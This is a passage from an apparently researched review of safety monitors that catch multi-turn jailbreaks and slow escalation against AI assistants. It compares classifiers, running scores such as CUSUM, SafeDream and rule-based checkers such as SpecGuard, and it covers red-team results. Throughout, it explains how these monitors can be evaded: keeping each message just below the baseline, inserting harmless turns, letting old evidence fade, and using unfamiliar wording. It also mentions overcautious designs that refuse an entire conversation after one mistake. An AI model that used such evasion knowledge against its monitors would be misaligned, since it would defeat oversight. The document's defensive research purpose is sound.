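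The latest version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing its reply, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the two, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

Anthropic had outside red-teamers attack each system to find its weaknesses, and paid them up to $35,000 for a method that worked on eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues count a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

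| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the older one. This is fairly good evidence that reading the reply in context helps. The evidence that the latest version is the safest is much weaker, because it rests on a single vulnerability in 198,000 queries. At the older system's rate, that many queries would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed four of the eight questions and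 the payment rules between tests, and the systems protected different Claude models.

No one in the bounty program found a method that worked on all eight questions against either staged system. Expert red-teamers outside the program found such methods for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the latest version and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

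The first staged system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction came from the stages. A newer classifier and more efficient software accounted for a factor of 3. Moving to the probe then cut compute by another factor of 8.

The refusal rates need similar care. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025. Yet their own rebuilt version of the old system refused only 0.073%, so most of that drop came before the exchange classifier. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the latest system scored traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. It is the share of all queries flagged, including any real attacks, so it isn't a false-positive rate. Nor is it comparable with the 2.8% of Hu and colleagues, who counted whole conversations and deliberately included many that looked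 suspicious. (What such rates mean for a shop's customers is a matter for the section on false alarms.)

The results are only indirect evidence about gradual erosion. The red-teamers could use any method, and Cunningham and colleagues count successes without separating slow escalation from attacks in one long message. The classifier can take earlier turns into account, but it is still unclear how much this helps against a patient attacker.

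### Google and OpenAI

In a published test on requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated out multi-turn attacks. These attacks are synthetic conversations that start out harmless or ambiguous and become openly malicious. The hard negatives develop in a similar way but never turn malicious. The researchers asked three Gemini models to classify whole inputs.

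| Classifier | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | Ordinary short requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5% | 19.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.9% | 13.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.4% | 14.8% | 0.7% |

The models rarely flagged ordinary requests, but they flagged between one in eight and one in five of the harmless security conversations. They also missed many attacks that ended in an explicit request, which should be easier to catch than attacks that never contain one. However, the set of harmless security conversations probably contains only 61, since every percentage reported for it is a multiple of 1/61, and the difference between Flash and Pro is only four conversations.

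Google reduces the cost of such classifiers in a similar way to Anthropic. A probe decides the clear cases, both positive and negative, and a language model decides the uncertain ones. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, by their weighted measure, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since put probes based on this work into its Gemini products, but these error rates come from test sets, not live traffic.

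OpenAI also uses two stages. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first scans messages in all conversations for content related to biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity. It sends anything relevant to a "safety reasoner," a language model that compares the content with a detailed list of threats and can block the reply. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes this kind of model as too slow and expensive to run on everything. The company sometimes runs it in the background while the user receives the reply, which saves time but can let some harmful text through before the verdict.

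Filtering by subject helps against slow attacks, because a conversation about pathogens gets a closer look even if no message in it seems malicious. It is weaker against attacks that reach the subject only at the end or never name it. On a deliberately difficult test set, the two stages together caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI reports these figures as recall for high-risk activity in general, so they don't isolate gradual escalation. Recall also doesn't measure how many legitimate researchers the system would stop.

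The UK AI Security Institute tested these safeguards with more access than a real attacker would have, including access to the safety reasoner's written reasoning. In every round, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. These are methods that work across many forbidden requests. OpenAI worked to fix the reported ones, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

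OpenAI has widened its use of context in two other ways. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for people in distress, whose risk may become clear only gradually. *Path to Astra* (2026), published before the release of a model with much stronger hacking abilities, reports that OpenAI has improved its handling of context across separate conversations and that its monitors now take in more context for high-risk users. That could help against an attacker who spreads a project over several chats, which a classifier limited to one conversation would miss. The figures it gives are for the model itself, which refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also warns that the extra checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

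## Can a monitor keep a running score instead of rereading everything?

A monitor can store a compact record of the conversation, update it after each turn and discard the text. The work per turn then stays the same however long the conversation runs. Hu and colleagues' detector does this only in part, because it keeps a summary of every message and so its record grows with the conversation. A running record has a fixed size, so each new turn has to share the space with all the earlier ones.

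At each turn, the monitor calculates

new record = f(old record, latest turn)

and bases its verdict on the result. DeepContext's record is a long list of numbers whose meaning a neural network learns in training. SafeDream adds up its evidence in a single number. With either design, the monitor can't recover a detail that an earlier update left out.

### How DeepContext updates its record

DeepContext, released in February 2026, first uses a version of BERT, a small language model, to convert the user's message into a list of 1,024 numbers, e_t. Albrethsen and colleagues trained this model to give more weight to words relevant to safety, so a demand to ignore earlier instructions should count for more than a greeting.

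A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, then combines e_t with the record from the previous turn, h_(t−1). A GRU is a network that carries information from one step to the next, and here its record is a list of 2,048 numbers. It starts by calculating two gates, which are lists of values between 0 and 1:

z_t = σ(W_z e_t + U_z h_(t−1) + b_z)

q_t = σ(W_q e_t + U_q h_(t−1) + b_q)

The network learns the W, U and b values in training, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reset gate, q_t, determines how much of the old record goes into a draft of the new one:

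h̃_t = tanh(W e_t + U(q_t ⊙ h_(t−1)) + b)

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and tanh keeps each result between −1 and 1. If the reset gate is near 0, the draft depends almost entirely on the latest message, which makes sense when the user has changed the subject. The update gate, z_t, then sets the mix of old record and draft:

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t−1) + z_t ⊙ h̃_t

Suppose one entry in the old record is 0.80 and the draft for that entry is 0.20. With an update gate of 0.1, the new entry is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74, close to the old value. With an update gate of 0.9, it is 0.26. The network recalculates the gates at every turn, so small talk can leave the record almost unchanged while a more revealing message changes much of it.

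This mixing can also blur a single blatant request. DeepContext therefore has a shortcut that keeps the current message visible. It expands the record into a longer list, φ(h_t), and attaches e_t to it unchanged:

R_t = [φ(h_t); e_t]

A final network converts R_t into a probability that the conversation is harmful. The shortcut lets it react to an explicit request in the first message.

The record's contents depend on how the network was trained. Albrethsen and colleagues trained theirs only to tell malicious examples from the rest, using 437,058 conversations and single prompts, about a fifth of them malicious. That training doesn't teach the network to store a delivery date, so it would probably fail to flag the refund conversation, however good its memory is.

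### DeepContext's test results

Albrethsen and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, but we can work it out from their other figures. DeepContext's recall was 0.83, so it caught about 174 of the 210 attacks. Its precision was 0.86, so it raised about 174 / 0.86 ≈ 203 alarms, of which about 28 were false. There were 800 harmless conversations, so the false-positive rate was about 3.5%. The same calculation gives the false-positive rates of the other systems.

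| Monitor | F1 | Recall | Precision | Implied false-positive rate | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 3.5% | 19 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 5.0% | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 3.1% | 125 ms |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 3.4% | 317 ms |
| Google Model Armor | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 81 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 1.8% | 64 ms |
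| AWS Prompt Attack Guardrails | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 18.7% | 235 ms |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 1.8% | 77 ms |

Granite Guardian and GPT-5 nano flagged about as many harmless conversations as DeepContext but caught far fewer attacks, so a more sensitive threshold doesn't fully explain DeepContext's advantage over them. The times for GPT-5 nano and the three cloud services include network delays. DeepContext also took 19 milliseconds on a much cheaper graphics chip, and 474 milliseconds without a graphics chip.

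It is less clear that the memory is responsible for this performance, because Albrethsen and colleagues didn't test a version without the GRU. DeepContext also beat all the other systems on a benchmark of single prompts, where there is no history to remember, with an F1 of 0.98 against 0.88 for the runner-up. At least some of its strength must therefore come from how it reads individual messages. In addition, a third of the attacks and a quarter of the harmless conversations in the multi-turn test came from collections also used for training, although Albrethsen and colleagues kept the individual samples separate.

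The attacks were also longer, with a median of seven turns against four for the harmless conversations, so a recurrent network could have learned to detect them partly by counting turns. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, found that the number of turns largely explained the near-perfect scores of their own attack classifiers. The company behind DeepContext sells monitors of this kind, so an independent test would be very useful.

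In a sample attack in the paper, the user's first three messages scored 0.11, 0.01 and 0.15. The fourth scored 0.86, and DeepContext blocked it. But that message was suspicious enough by itself that the shortcut alone might have triggered the block.

Mishra and colleagues built a much smaller GRU monitor, with about 52,000 parameters. It receives eight numbers per turn, including how far the topic has moved from the start, how much sensitive information the assistant has disclosed and whether the assistant's refusals are becoming rarer. On attacks written by people, the best version had an AUROC of 0.929. Of the two models that read full transcripts, the small Llama Guard scored well below this but Qwen3Guard scored higher, so a compact record isn't always more accurate than rereading.

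Keeping a running score didn't always save much time, either. The GRU took a fraction of a millisecond, but the software that produced its inputs reread the growing conversation. That software's time per turn rose from 73 milliseconds in 8-turn conversations to 1,743 in 128-turn ones. A monitor gets the full saving only if none of its parts reread earlier turns.

### Adding up weak evidence

SafeDream's running score uses cumulative-sum detection, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It suits cases where no single observation is alarming but many in a row are slightly too high.

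Suppose a classifier gives turn *t* a risk of p_t, between 0 and 1. The method first converts this into log-odds:

L_t = ln(p_t / (1 − p_t)).

A risk of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and lower risks have negative values. Let *k* be the average log-odds of turns in harmless conversations. The running score starts at G_0 = 0 and changes with each turn:

G_t = max(0, G_(t−1) + L_t − k).

The monitor raises an alarm when G_t reaches a threshold. In this invented example, the threshold is 4 and *k* is −2, which corresponds to a typical harmless risk of about 0.12.

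| Turn | Risk p_t | Log-odds L_t | Added to the score (L_t − k) | Running score G_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | −1.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −1.39 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.85 | 1.15 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 0.35 | −0.62 | 1.38 | 3.15 |
| 5 | 0.40 | −0.41 | 1.59 | 4.75 |

The alarm comes at turn 5, although a single-message filter with a risk threshold of 0.5 would pass all five turns.

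The score can't fall below zero. Without that floor, twenty very harmless turns at the start would push it far below zero, and an attacker could then do a lot before it rose back to zero.

One odd message has only a temporary effect. If a customer's messages normally have a risk of 0.05 and one has a risk of 0.60, the score jumps to 2.41. It then loses 0.94 with each ordinary message and returns to zero after three. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies the method inside a single prompt to detect long stretches of text that a language model predicts unusually poorly, without reacting to brief spikes.

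### Choosing the baseline and the threshold

Yan and colleagues set *k* at the harmless average, so the additions and subtractions in a harmless conversation cancel out on average. But a chance run of slightly high risks can still push the score up, and given enough turns, one will push it over any fixed threshold. If the log-odds of successive turns vary independently around *k* with a standard deviation of 1, a harmless conversation's score reaches 4 after about 27 turns on average.

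Raising *k* by 0.5 extends that to about 340 turns but also slows detection of real attacks. In the example above, the alarm would come at turn 7 instead of turn 5 if the attacker's later messages stayed at a risk of 0.40. Conversations in the published tests are mostly much shorter than 27 turns, so those tests would hardly reveal the problem. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts*, a lower offset raised F1 for all six language models, perhaps because a single prompt usually ends before the score can creep up.

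*k* also has to match the service. If the average log-odds for a shop's customers is −1.8 but the monitor is set for −2, the score rises by 0.2 per turn and reaches 4 after about 20 turns of ordinary conversation.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes another way to set the alarm, a 2025 framework called E-valuator. Applied to conversations, it would compare how likely the scores so far are in an attack with how likely they are in a harmless conversation:

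M_t = P(scores so far | attack) / P(scores so far | harmless).

If the monitor raises an alarm only when M_t reaches 1/α, the chance that a harmless conversation ever triggers it is at most α. A threshold of 20, for example, keeps that chance at or below 5%. Unlike with CUSUM, this limit holds however long the conversation lasts. But it is exact only if the monitor has the right probabilities for harmless conversations, and a real monitor has to estimate them from past data.

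Yan and colleagues cite a 1986 proof that CUSUM detects a change with the least delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes independent observations with known distributions before and after the change, but each message in a conversation responds to earlier ones. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends looking for a change in how each turn depends on the previous ones, which is a harder statistical problem.

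A detector set to strictly limit false alarms can also miss small changes. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested the Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of CUSUM, on systems that grade language models' answers. With its threshold set to limit false alarms, the detector missed a subtle but real shift in the grading.

### How SafeDream looks ahead

SafeDream, published in April 2026, adds simulation to the running score so that it can raise an alarm earlier. Before each reply, it reads the internal activity of the assistant, here the open model Qwen2.5-7B, and condenses it into 69 numbers. Five measure activity that earlier researchers had linked to refusing harmful requests, and SafeDream learns the rest in training. A small network converts the 69 numbers into a risk estimate, which goes into the cumulative sum.

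SafeDream raises an alarm if the sum reaches the threshold and lets the conversation continue if the sum is low. If the sum falls in the gray zone between them, where the evidence is suspicious but inconclusive, SafeDream simulates what might happen next.

It runs eight attack futures and eight harmless ones, each three turns long. For every simulated turn, it picks a user message at random from the attacks or the harmless conversations in its training data. It doesn't generate any text. A second small network predicts how the 69 numbers would change after that message, and SafeDream updates the cumulative sum as if the turn had really happened. It then compares the averages:

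V_t = average final score in attack futures − average final score in harmless futures.

A large V_t triggers an early alarm. In a made-up example, the current score is 3 and the threshold is 4. If the attack futures end at 9 on average and the harmless futures at 2.5, V_t is 6.5, which suggests that the assistant would give in easily. If the attack futures end at 4 on average instead, V_t is 1.5 and the assistant looks more robust.

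V_t therefore measures how vulnerable the conversation is, but gives little evidence of whether this user wants to exploit it. An honest chemistry student could bring the assistant to the same vulnerable state as an attacker. Evidence of the user's intent comes mostly from the running score, which has to enter the gray zone before any simulation starts.

### SafeDream's results

Yan and colleagues tested SafeDream on three collections of attacks. XGuard-Train has about 30,000 conversations of around five turns. SafeDialBench has about 4,000, in two languages and with seven attack strategies. SafeMTData has about 1,700, averaging nearly nine turns each. For every attack, GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation on the same topic and of similar length, so neither topic nor length should reveal which conversations are attacks.

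Each cell shows the average detection lead in turns, followed by the false-positive rate.

| Method | XGuard-Train | SafeDialBench | SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDream | 1.11, 7.9% | 1.20, 6.6% | 1.06, 8.0% |
| TARS | 0.38, 5.9% | 0.55, 5.7% | 0.31, 4.2% |
| SelfDefend | −0.07, 22.0% | −0.18, 11.5% | −0.35, 23.8% |
| WildGuard | −0.53, 22.4% | −0.89, 17.7% | −0.68, 19.4% |

The test included five guard models that judged each turn separately, among them SelfDefend and WildGuard. All five had negative leads on all three benchmarks, which means that on average they reacted only after the assistant had produced harmful content. SelfDefend had the shortest average delay of the five on each benchmark.

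TARS raised fewer false alarms than SafeDream on every benchmark. TARS retrains the assistant to resist attacks, and Yan and colleagues counted a refusal by the retrained model as an alarm. They acknowledge that such a model has an advantage on false positives because it rarely refuses harmless requests. But the test was also artificial for TARS, because the retrained model had to continue conversations that already contained the original model's replies, including any concessions. The attacks might have gone differently if the retrained model had been answering from the start.

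SafeDream doesn't change the assistant, but it needs access to the model's internal activity, so companies can't run it on a closed model they reach only through an API. Yan and colleagues tested only one assistant and say SafeDream would need retraining for others.

The comparison included no other conversation-level monitor, such as a guard model given the full transcript, so it doesn't show that a running score is better than rereading. SafeDream was also trained on other conversations from the same benchmarks, while the guard models were used as released. The harmless conversations were probably easier than real ones, because GPT-4o rewrote any conversation with a turn that a safety classifier flagged. Real customers' borderline questions aren't filtered this way, so the false-positive rate in practice could well exceed 8%.

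Yan and colleagues removed parts of SafeDream to see what each contributed on XGuard-Train.

| Version | Recall | Lead | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeDream | 88.7% | 1.11 | 7.9% |
| Without simulation | 75.4% | 0.53 | 10.2% |
| Without the cumulative sum | 93.8% | 1.49 | 13.8% |
| Attack futures only | 86.2% | 1.01 | 25.6% |
| Without the five refusal measures | 78.8% | 0.33 | 15.5% |
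| Without the network that predicts changes | 83.0% | 0.30 | 9.8% |

Without the cumulative sum, SafeDream catches more attacks and catches them earlier, but it flags nearly twice as many harmless conversations. The simulation accounts for about half of the lead. It has to include harmless futures, because almost any conversation looks dangerous if SafeDream simulates only attackers continuing it.

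SafeDream's false positive rate was higher without the simulation (10.2%) than with it (7.9%). This is puzzling because the simulation only gives SafeDream an additional way to raise an alarm, so removing it alone should never increase false positives. The versions probably also differed in their training or thresholds, so the exact contribution of each part is uncertain.

Another test gives better evidence that SafeDream uses the history. When Yan and colleagues shuffled the order of the turns, AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.633. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that depends much less on order. It uses a language model to rate each message from 1 to 5, adds to the rating if earlier turns looked suspicious, and adds a further penalty if the score hasn't fallen for three turns in a row. Shuffling the history raised the success rate of one kind of attack only from 0.7% to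 1.3% on one assistant and from 0.8% to 1.2% on another. Although THRD keeps a running score, it still rereads the whole history at each turn to find those suspicious signs, and its checks take 15 to 22 seconds.

### How a running score can fail

The choice of how to combine the turns can make persistence invisible. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves this for weighted averages. If every turn has a risk of *s*, and later turns have larger weights w_i, the average is

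Σ(s × w_i) / Σw_i = s,

whether there are two turns or two hundred. With a threshold of 0.7, a user whose every message scores 0.5 never triggers an alarm. Dilution by a harmless opening can also hide a rising trend. In the CUSUM example, the plain average of the five risks is 0.27, much lower than the latest risk of 0.40.

Corll instead takes the highest risk of any turn and adds up to 0.45, depending on the share of turns that look suspicious, with further additions for variety and escalation. Four turns at 0.5 then score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. This caught 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless conversations, but Corll had built nearly all the attacks from the kinds of suspicious phrases the monitor looks for. On SafeMTData, where the individual messages contain no such phrases, it caught none because it had no evidence to add up. SafeDream, which uses a much richer signal from each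 turn, caught 89.7% of the attacks from that collection.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, found a similar problem in 100-turn conversations about budgets, inventories and other changing records. The models' accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, but their answers stayed fairly consistent and coherent. CUSUM and four other detectors, applied to signals such as consistency and coherence, gave no early warning that worked consistently across models. Şenol also calculated that the detectors could reliably find only very large drops within a single conversation. The study measured mistakes rather than broken rules, but an assistant that grants unauthorized refunds in coherent, consistent answers might also look normal to a monitor.

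A patient attacker can exploit the baseline. In the CUSUM example, a user whose messages all have a risk of 0.11 adds nothing to the score, even after a hundred turns. An attacker can also lower the score by sending harmless messages in between. We know little about how often this would work, because published tests rarely include slow attacks. In nearly all of the attacks it was tested on, THRD first refused within three turns, and Ma and colleagues expect attacks that spread their intent over longer conversations to be harder.

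Many running scores also let old evidence fade, and no rate of fading suits every case. Suppose each turn adds 0.5 to a score with an alarm threshold of 4. If the score loses 20% of its value per turn, it levels off at 2.5 and never triggers an alarm. If it loses 5%, the alarm comes at the tenth turn, but the effect of one misjudged message from an honest customer takes 14 turns to fade by half. DeepContext's record can fade too, and with an update gate of 0.2 at every turn, only about 1% of an entry's original value remains after 20 turns. Mishra and colleagues suggest fading and pruning to save memory, but warn that a monitor may then miss the connection when a person or fact from turn 5 comes up again at turn 45.

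THRD, by contrast, refuses everything in a conversation after the first refusal. This lowered the success rate of one attack from 5.2% to 1.6%. However, Ma and colleagues measured unnecessary refusals only on single prompts, so their figures don't include customers who are refused for the rest of a conversation because of one mistake. They acknowledge that the policy may be too strict for general use.

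A monitor that learns from examples how to keep its record may also fail on unfamiliar attacks. Mishra and colleagues trained their GRU on two kinds of attack and tested it on a third. It did slightly worse than chance at ranking attacks that split a forbidden request into small parts above harmless conversations. For attacks that gather facts about a private person, it scored every harmless conversation as riskier than every attack. Those harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie and contained more recognizable names. In a version of the test with more varied wording, training on four kinds of attack instead of two raised the average AUROC on unfamiliar kinds from 0.38 to 0.63.

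The alarm threshold can be just as fragile. With a threshold chosen on artificial attacks, one version of the monitor flagged all 1,000 ordinary chats in a public collection. Raising the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 eliminated these false alarms, and the monitor still caught every attack in the artificial test set. Mishra and colleagues chose the new threshold using the same 1,000 chats, so the false alarm rate could easily rise again with different customers.

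## Can forbidden patterns of conversation be written as explicit rules?

Unlike a running score, which shows only that a conversation has become risky, an explicit rule can produce an alarm that identifies the forbidden pattern and the turns that completed it. In the refund case, the alarm would point to turn 1, where the customer gave the delivery date, and turn 8, where the assistant granted the refund, so a member of staff could check it in a minute.

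SpecGuard, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, applies this idea to requests for harmful content. It extracts yes-or-no facts from each turn and checks whether they match one of ten forbidden patterns. It needs no training and doesn't call a language model.

### Turning a conversation into facts

SpecGuard looks for 15 facts. Six describe the user's message, such as whether it states a harmful goal, asks for workable steps or asks the assistant to continue. Seven describe the reply, including whether it has substantive content, gives a procedure or effectively refuses. The last two summarize the history by recording whether the conversation currently concerns a harmful goal and whether an earlier turn established the goal the user is now referring to.

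The facts come from 52 text matchers, which search English and Chinese text for words, phrases and structures such as numbered steps. Six more matchers link requests to earlier ones. Recording a fact often requires more than one match. For example, SpecGuard records detailed harmful help only when vocabulary from a dangerous subject, signs of a procedure, and a specific parameter or piece of code appear close together, with no refusal.

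Li and colleagues wanted the facts to be observations, not verdicts, because a fact like "the assistant delivered something harmful" would make the rules only repeat a classifier's output. They ban 11 labels of this kind, but the distinction is not sharp. SpecGuard ignores the label "harmful delivery" yet accepts "harmful action details delivered" as evidence of a procedure. A single match can also establish two facts. Some matches for harmful requests count as both a harmful goal and a request for steps. A match for a harmful artifact in the reply counts as both substantive content and help with carrying out the goal, so these two matches are enough to complete a forbidden pattern.

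### One pattern over four turns

Li and colleagues write the patterns in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. They need only two of its operators. "Eventually," written F, means that something is true at some turn of the conversation. "Next," written X, means that it is true at the turn immediately after. Four patterns concern a single turn and six link adjacent turns. One of the six is

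F(harmful goal ∧ X(request to continue ∧ detailed help)),

where ∧ means "and." The conversation matches if the user states a harmful goal at some turn, then asks the assistant to continue at the next turn and gets detailed help. "Detailed help" is shorthand for a reply that has substantive content, doesn't effectively refuse, and includes at least one of four things: a procedure, a specific method, something that enables action, or harmful content aimed at a particular target.

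SpecGuard compiles each pattern into a state machine, a small program that is always in one of a few states and can change state after each turn. The machine for this pattern has three states.

| Turn | Events | Relevant facts | State afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user states a forbidden goal and the assistant refuses | Harmful goal | Waiting |
| 2 | The user changes the subject | None | Searching |
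| 3 | The user returns to the goal and the assistant refuses again | Harmful goal | Waiting |
| 4 | The user asks the assistant to continue and it gives a procedure | Request to continue, detailed help | Violated |

The alarm lists turns 3 and 4. By then the machine has no record of turn 1, because the change of subject at turn 2 sent it back to searching. An attacker could exploit this by putting a harmless turn between the goal and the request to continue.

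The two facts about history are meant to close that gap. When a user refers back to something, SpecGuard looks for an earlier turn that established a goal in the same risk category and is still active. If it finds one, it records the connection as a fact about the current turn, so a pattern that spans only two turns can depend on a goal from much earlier. But SpecGuard misses the connection if the user never stated a recognizable goal, or if the pieces of the plan belong to different risk categories.

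### Waiting for the assistant to help

All ten patterns require substantive help from the assistant, so SpecGuard does not flag a user who asks ten alarming questions if the assistant refuses them all. This should protect people who are curious, phrase things clumsily or are writing a crime novel. It also means the alarm usually comes when the assistant is already complying, so the detection lead is around zero.

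An operator can still stop the harmful reply by having SpecGuard check each draft before the user sees it. But with some patterns, the user gets part of the harmful help anyway. For example, one pattern matches only when the assistant gives detailed help in two consecutive turns, so the user receives the first reply unless another pattern matches sooner. SpecGuard also doesn't update its record of the conversation when it withholds a draft, so a blocked attempt doesn't make the next one look more suspicious.

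### SpecGuard's results

Li and colleagues compared SpecGuard with four guard models on 10,075 conversations. Each result below lists recall, then the false-positive rate. The last column shows the guard model with the highest F1 on each test.

| Test | Conversations | SpecGuard | Best guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 3,602 | 98.4%, 2.8% | GuardReasoner: 62.7%, 3.0% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 3,639 | 96.9%, 10.7% | WildGuard: 48.8%, 0.9% |
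| SafeMTData | 2,834 | 90.7%, 3.6% | GuardReasoner: 58.3%, 6.5% |

SpecGuard took about 14 milliseconds per turn on an Apple M4 processor. But the guard models judged each turn separately, so the test doesn't show whether SpecGuard would beat a classifier that reads the whole conversation.

The rules about order contributed fairly little. With the facts held fixed, adding the six cross-turn patterns caught 25 more attacks on the Chinese test, 172 on the English one and 184 on SafeMTData, and raised 20 more false alarms in total. These were between 1% and 12% of the attacks SpecGuard caught on each test. The four single-turn patterns caught the rest, although one of them uses a fact about the conversation's history. Most of SpecGuard's advantage over the guard models therefore seems to come from how it extracts facts.

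We know little about how reliable that extraction is. Li and colleagues say they evaluate missing and spurious facts separately, but they report no accuracy for any of the 15, so we can't tell which facts cause the extraction errors included in the overall results. SpecGuard's 90.7% with text matching is striking because Corll's phrase matcher caught nothing on SafeMTData. One likely reason for the difference is that Corll's monitor scans the user's messages for manipulative wording, while SpecGuard also reads the replies, where any harmful content has to appear. Unfamiliar wording, a code or a third language could still defeat SpecGuard.

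The false-positive rates are also hard to interpret because Li and colleagues don't describe the 3,255 harmless conversations. These probably came from outside SafeDialBench, which has about 4,000 attacks across both languages, nearly all of them accounted for by the 3,986 attacks in this test. The conversations averaged only about five turns, too few to test the facts about history over long spans.

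### What an audit trail proves

For each alarm, SpecGuard stores a record of the pattern, the turns involved, the facts that matched and the text supporting them, along with digital fingerprints of the rule and the sequence of facts. Anyone with this record can rerun the check. Li and colleagues reran the checks for 995 alarms on randomly generated sequences of facts. These alarms had 1,652 records because one sequence can match several patterns, and the result was the same for every record.

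The test proves that the alarms follow from the recorded facts, but not that those facts are true. If a matcher mistakes a lecture on laboratory safety for a recipe, replaying the record will reproduce the same false alarm. But unlike a single probability from a neural network, the record shows a reviewer which phrase caused the mistake, so the reviewer can overturn the decision and correct the matcher.

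### Rules for an operator's own policies

A shop's rules depend on different facts from the ones SpecGuard uses. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) use a language model to label events in a conversation and temporal logic to track their order. One of their example rules forbids shipping a product before the customer's payment is confirmed. They found that language models judge such rules less accurately as the events get further apart and as the number of rules and event types grows. When even small models only had to label events, they matched or beat leading models that judged compliance by themselves.

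The refund rule would be "always, if the assistant grants a refund, the delivery was at most 30 days ago." Checking this rule requires arithmetic as well as the order of events. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that can store a value from an earlier event and later compare it with a limit. Such a monitor, given the delivery date from turn 1, could block the refund at turn 8, however sympathetic the turns in between were.

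Explicit rules work best on actions, such as issuing a refund through the shop's software, because a monitor can recognize these without interpreting any text. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks actions in retail customer service and airline booking. If the assistant starts to generate a forbidden action, Agent-C backs up and generates a permitted one. A promise made in ordinary language is harder to catch because a model or matcher has to recognize it. Promises can still cost a company money. Alamdari and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot's false statements.

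*SoK* (2026), a survey, describes TemporalGuard, which checks conversations against temporal rules about what has happened so far. *CaMeLoT* (2026) attributes TemporalGuard to Cohen and colleagues. The survey appeared a month before Li and colleagues' paper, although they believe they were the first to apply this kind of checking to conversations.

### Asking a language model to judge the history

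Three other systems replace the text matchers with a language model that receives instructions but no special training. They differ mainly in how they combine its judgments.

THRD, published in June 2026, adds some or all of a history score, *H*, to its 1-to-5 rating of the current message, *R*. Ma and colleagues calculate *H* from two judgments by the model: whether the earlier turns show harmful intent and whether the previous reply could help someone do harm. The total is

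R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H.

THRD answers normally up to a score of 2, answers cautiously up to 3.5 and refuses above that. Suppose *H* is 2. A message rated 1 then scores 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 and gets a cautious answer, while a message rated 3 scores 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 and gets a refusal. With a clean history, the message rated 3 would have received a cautious answer. At a rating of 5, the history adds nothing because THRD would refuse anyway.

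On one set of harmful requests, THRD cut the success rate of X-Teaming from 100% to 4.0% against Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% against Llama 3 8B. Refusals of harmless single prompts rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models. Ma and colleagues tried seven versions of the formula against another attack and found little difference, with the attack's success rate staying below 2% each time. When they removed the judgment of earlier turns, X-Teaming's success rate against Llama rose from 1.6% to 26.1%.

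Kulkarni and Namer (2025), in *Temporal Context Awareness*, carry part of the old score forward:

new score = α × old score + β × risk of this exchange + γ × pattern risk.

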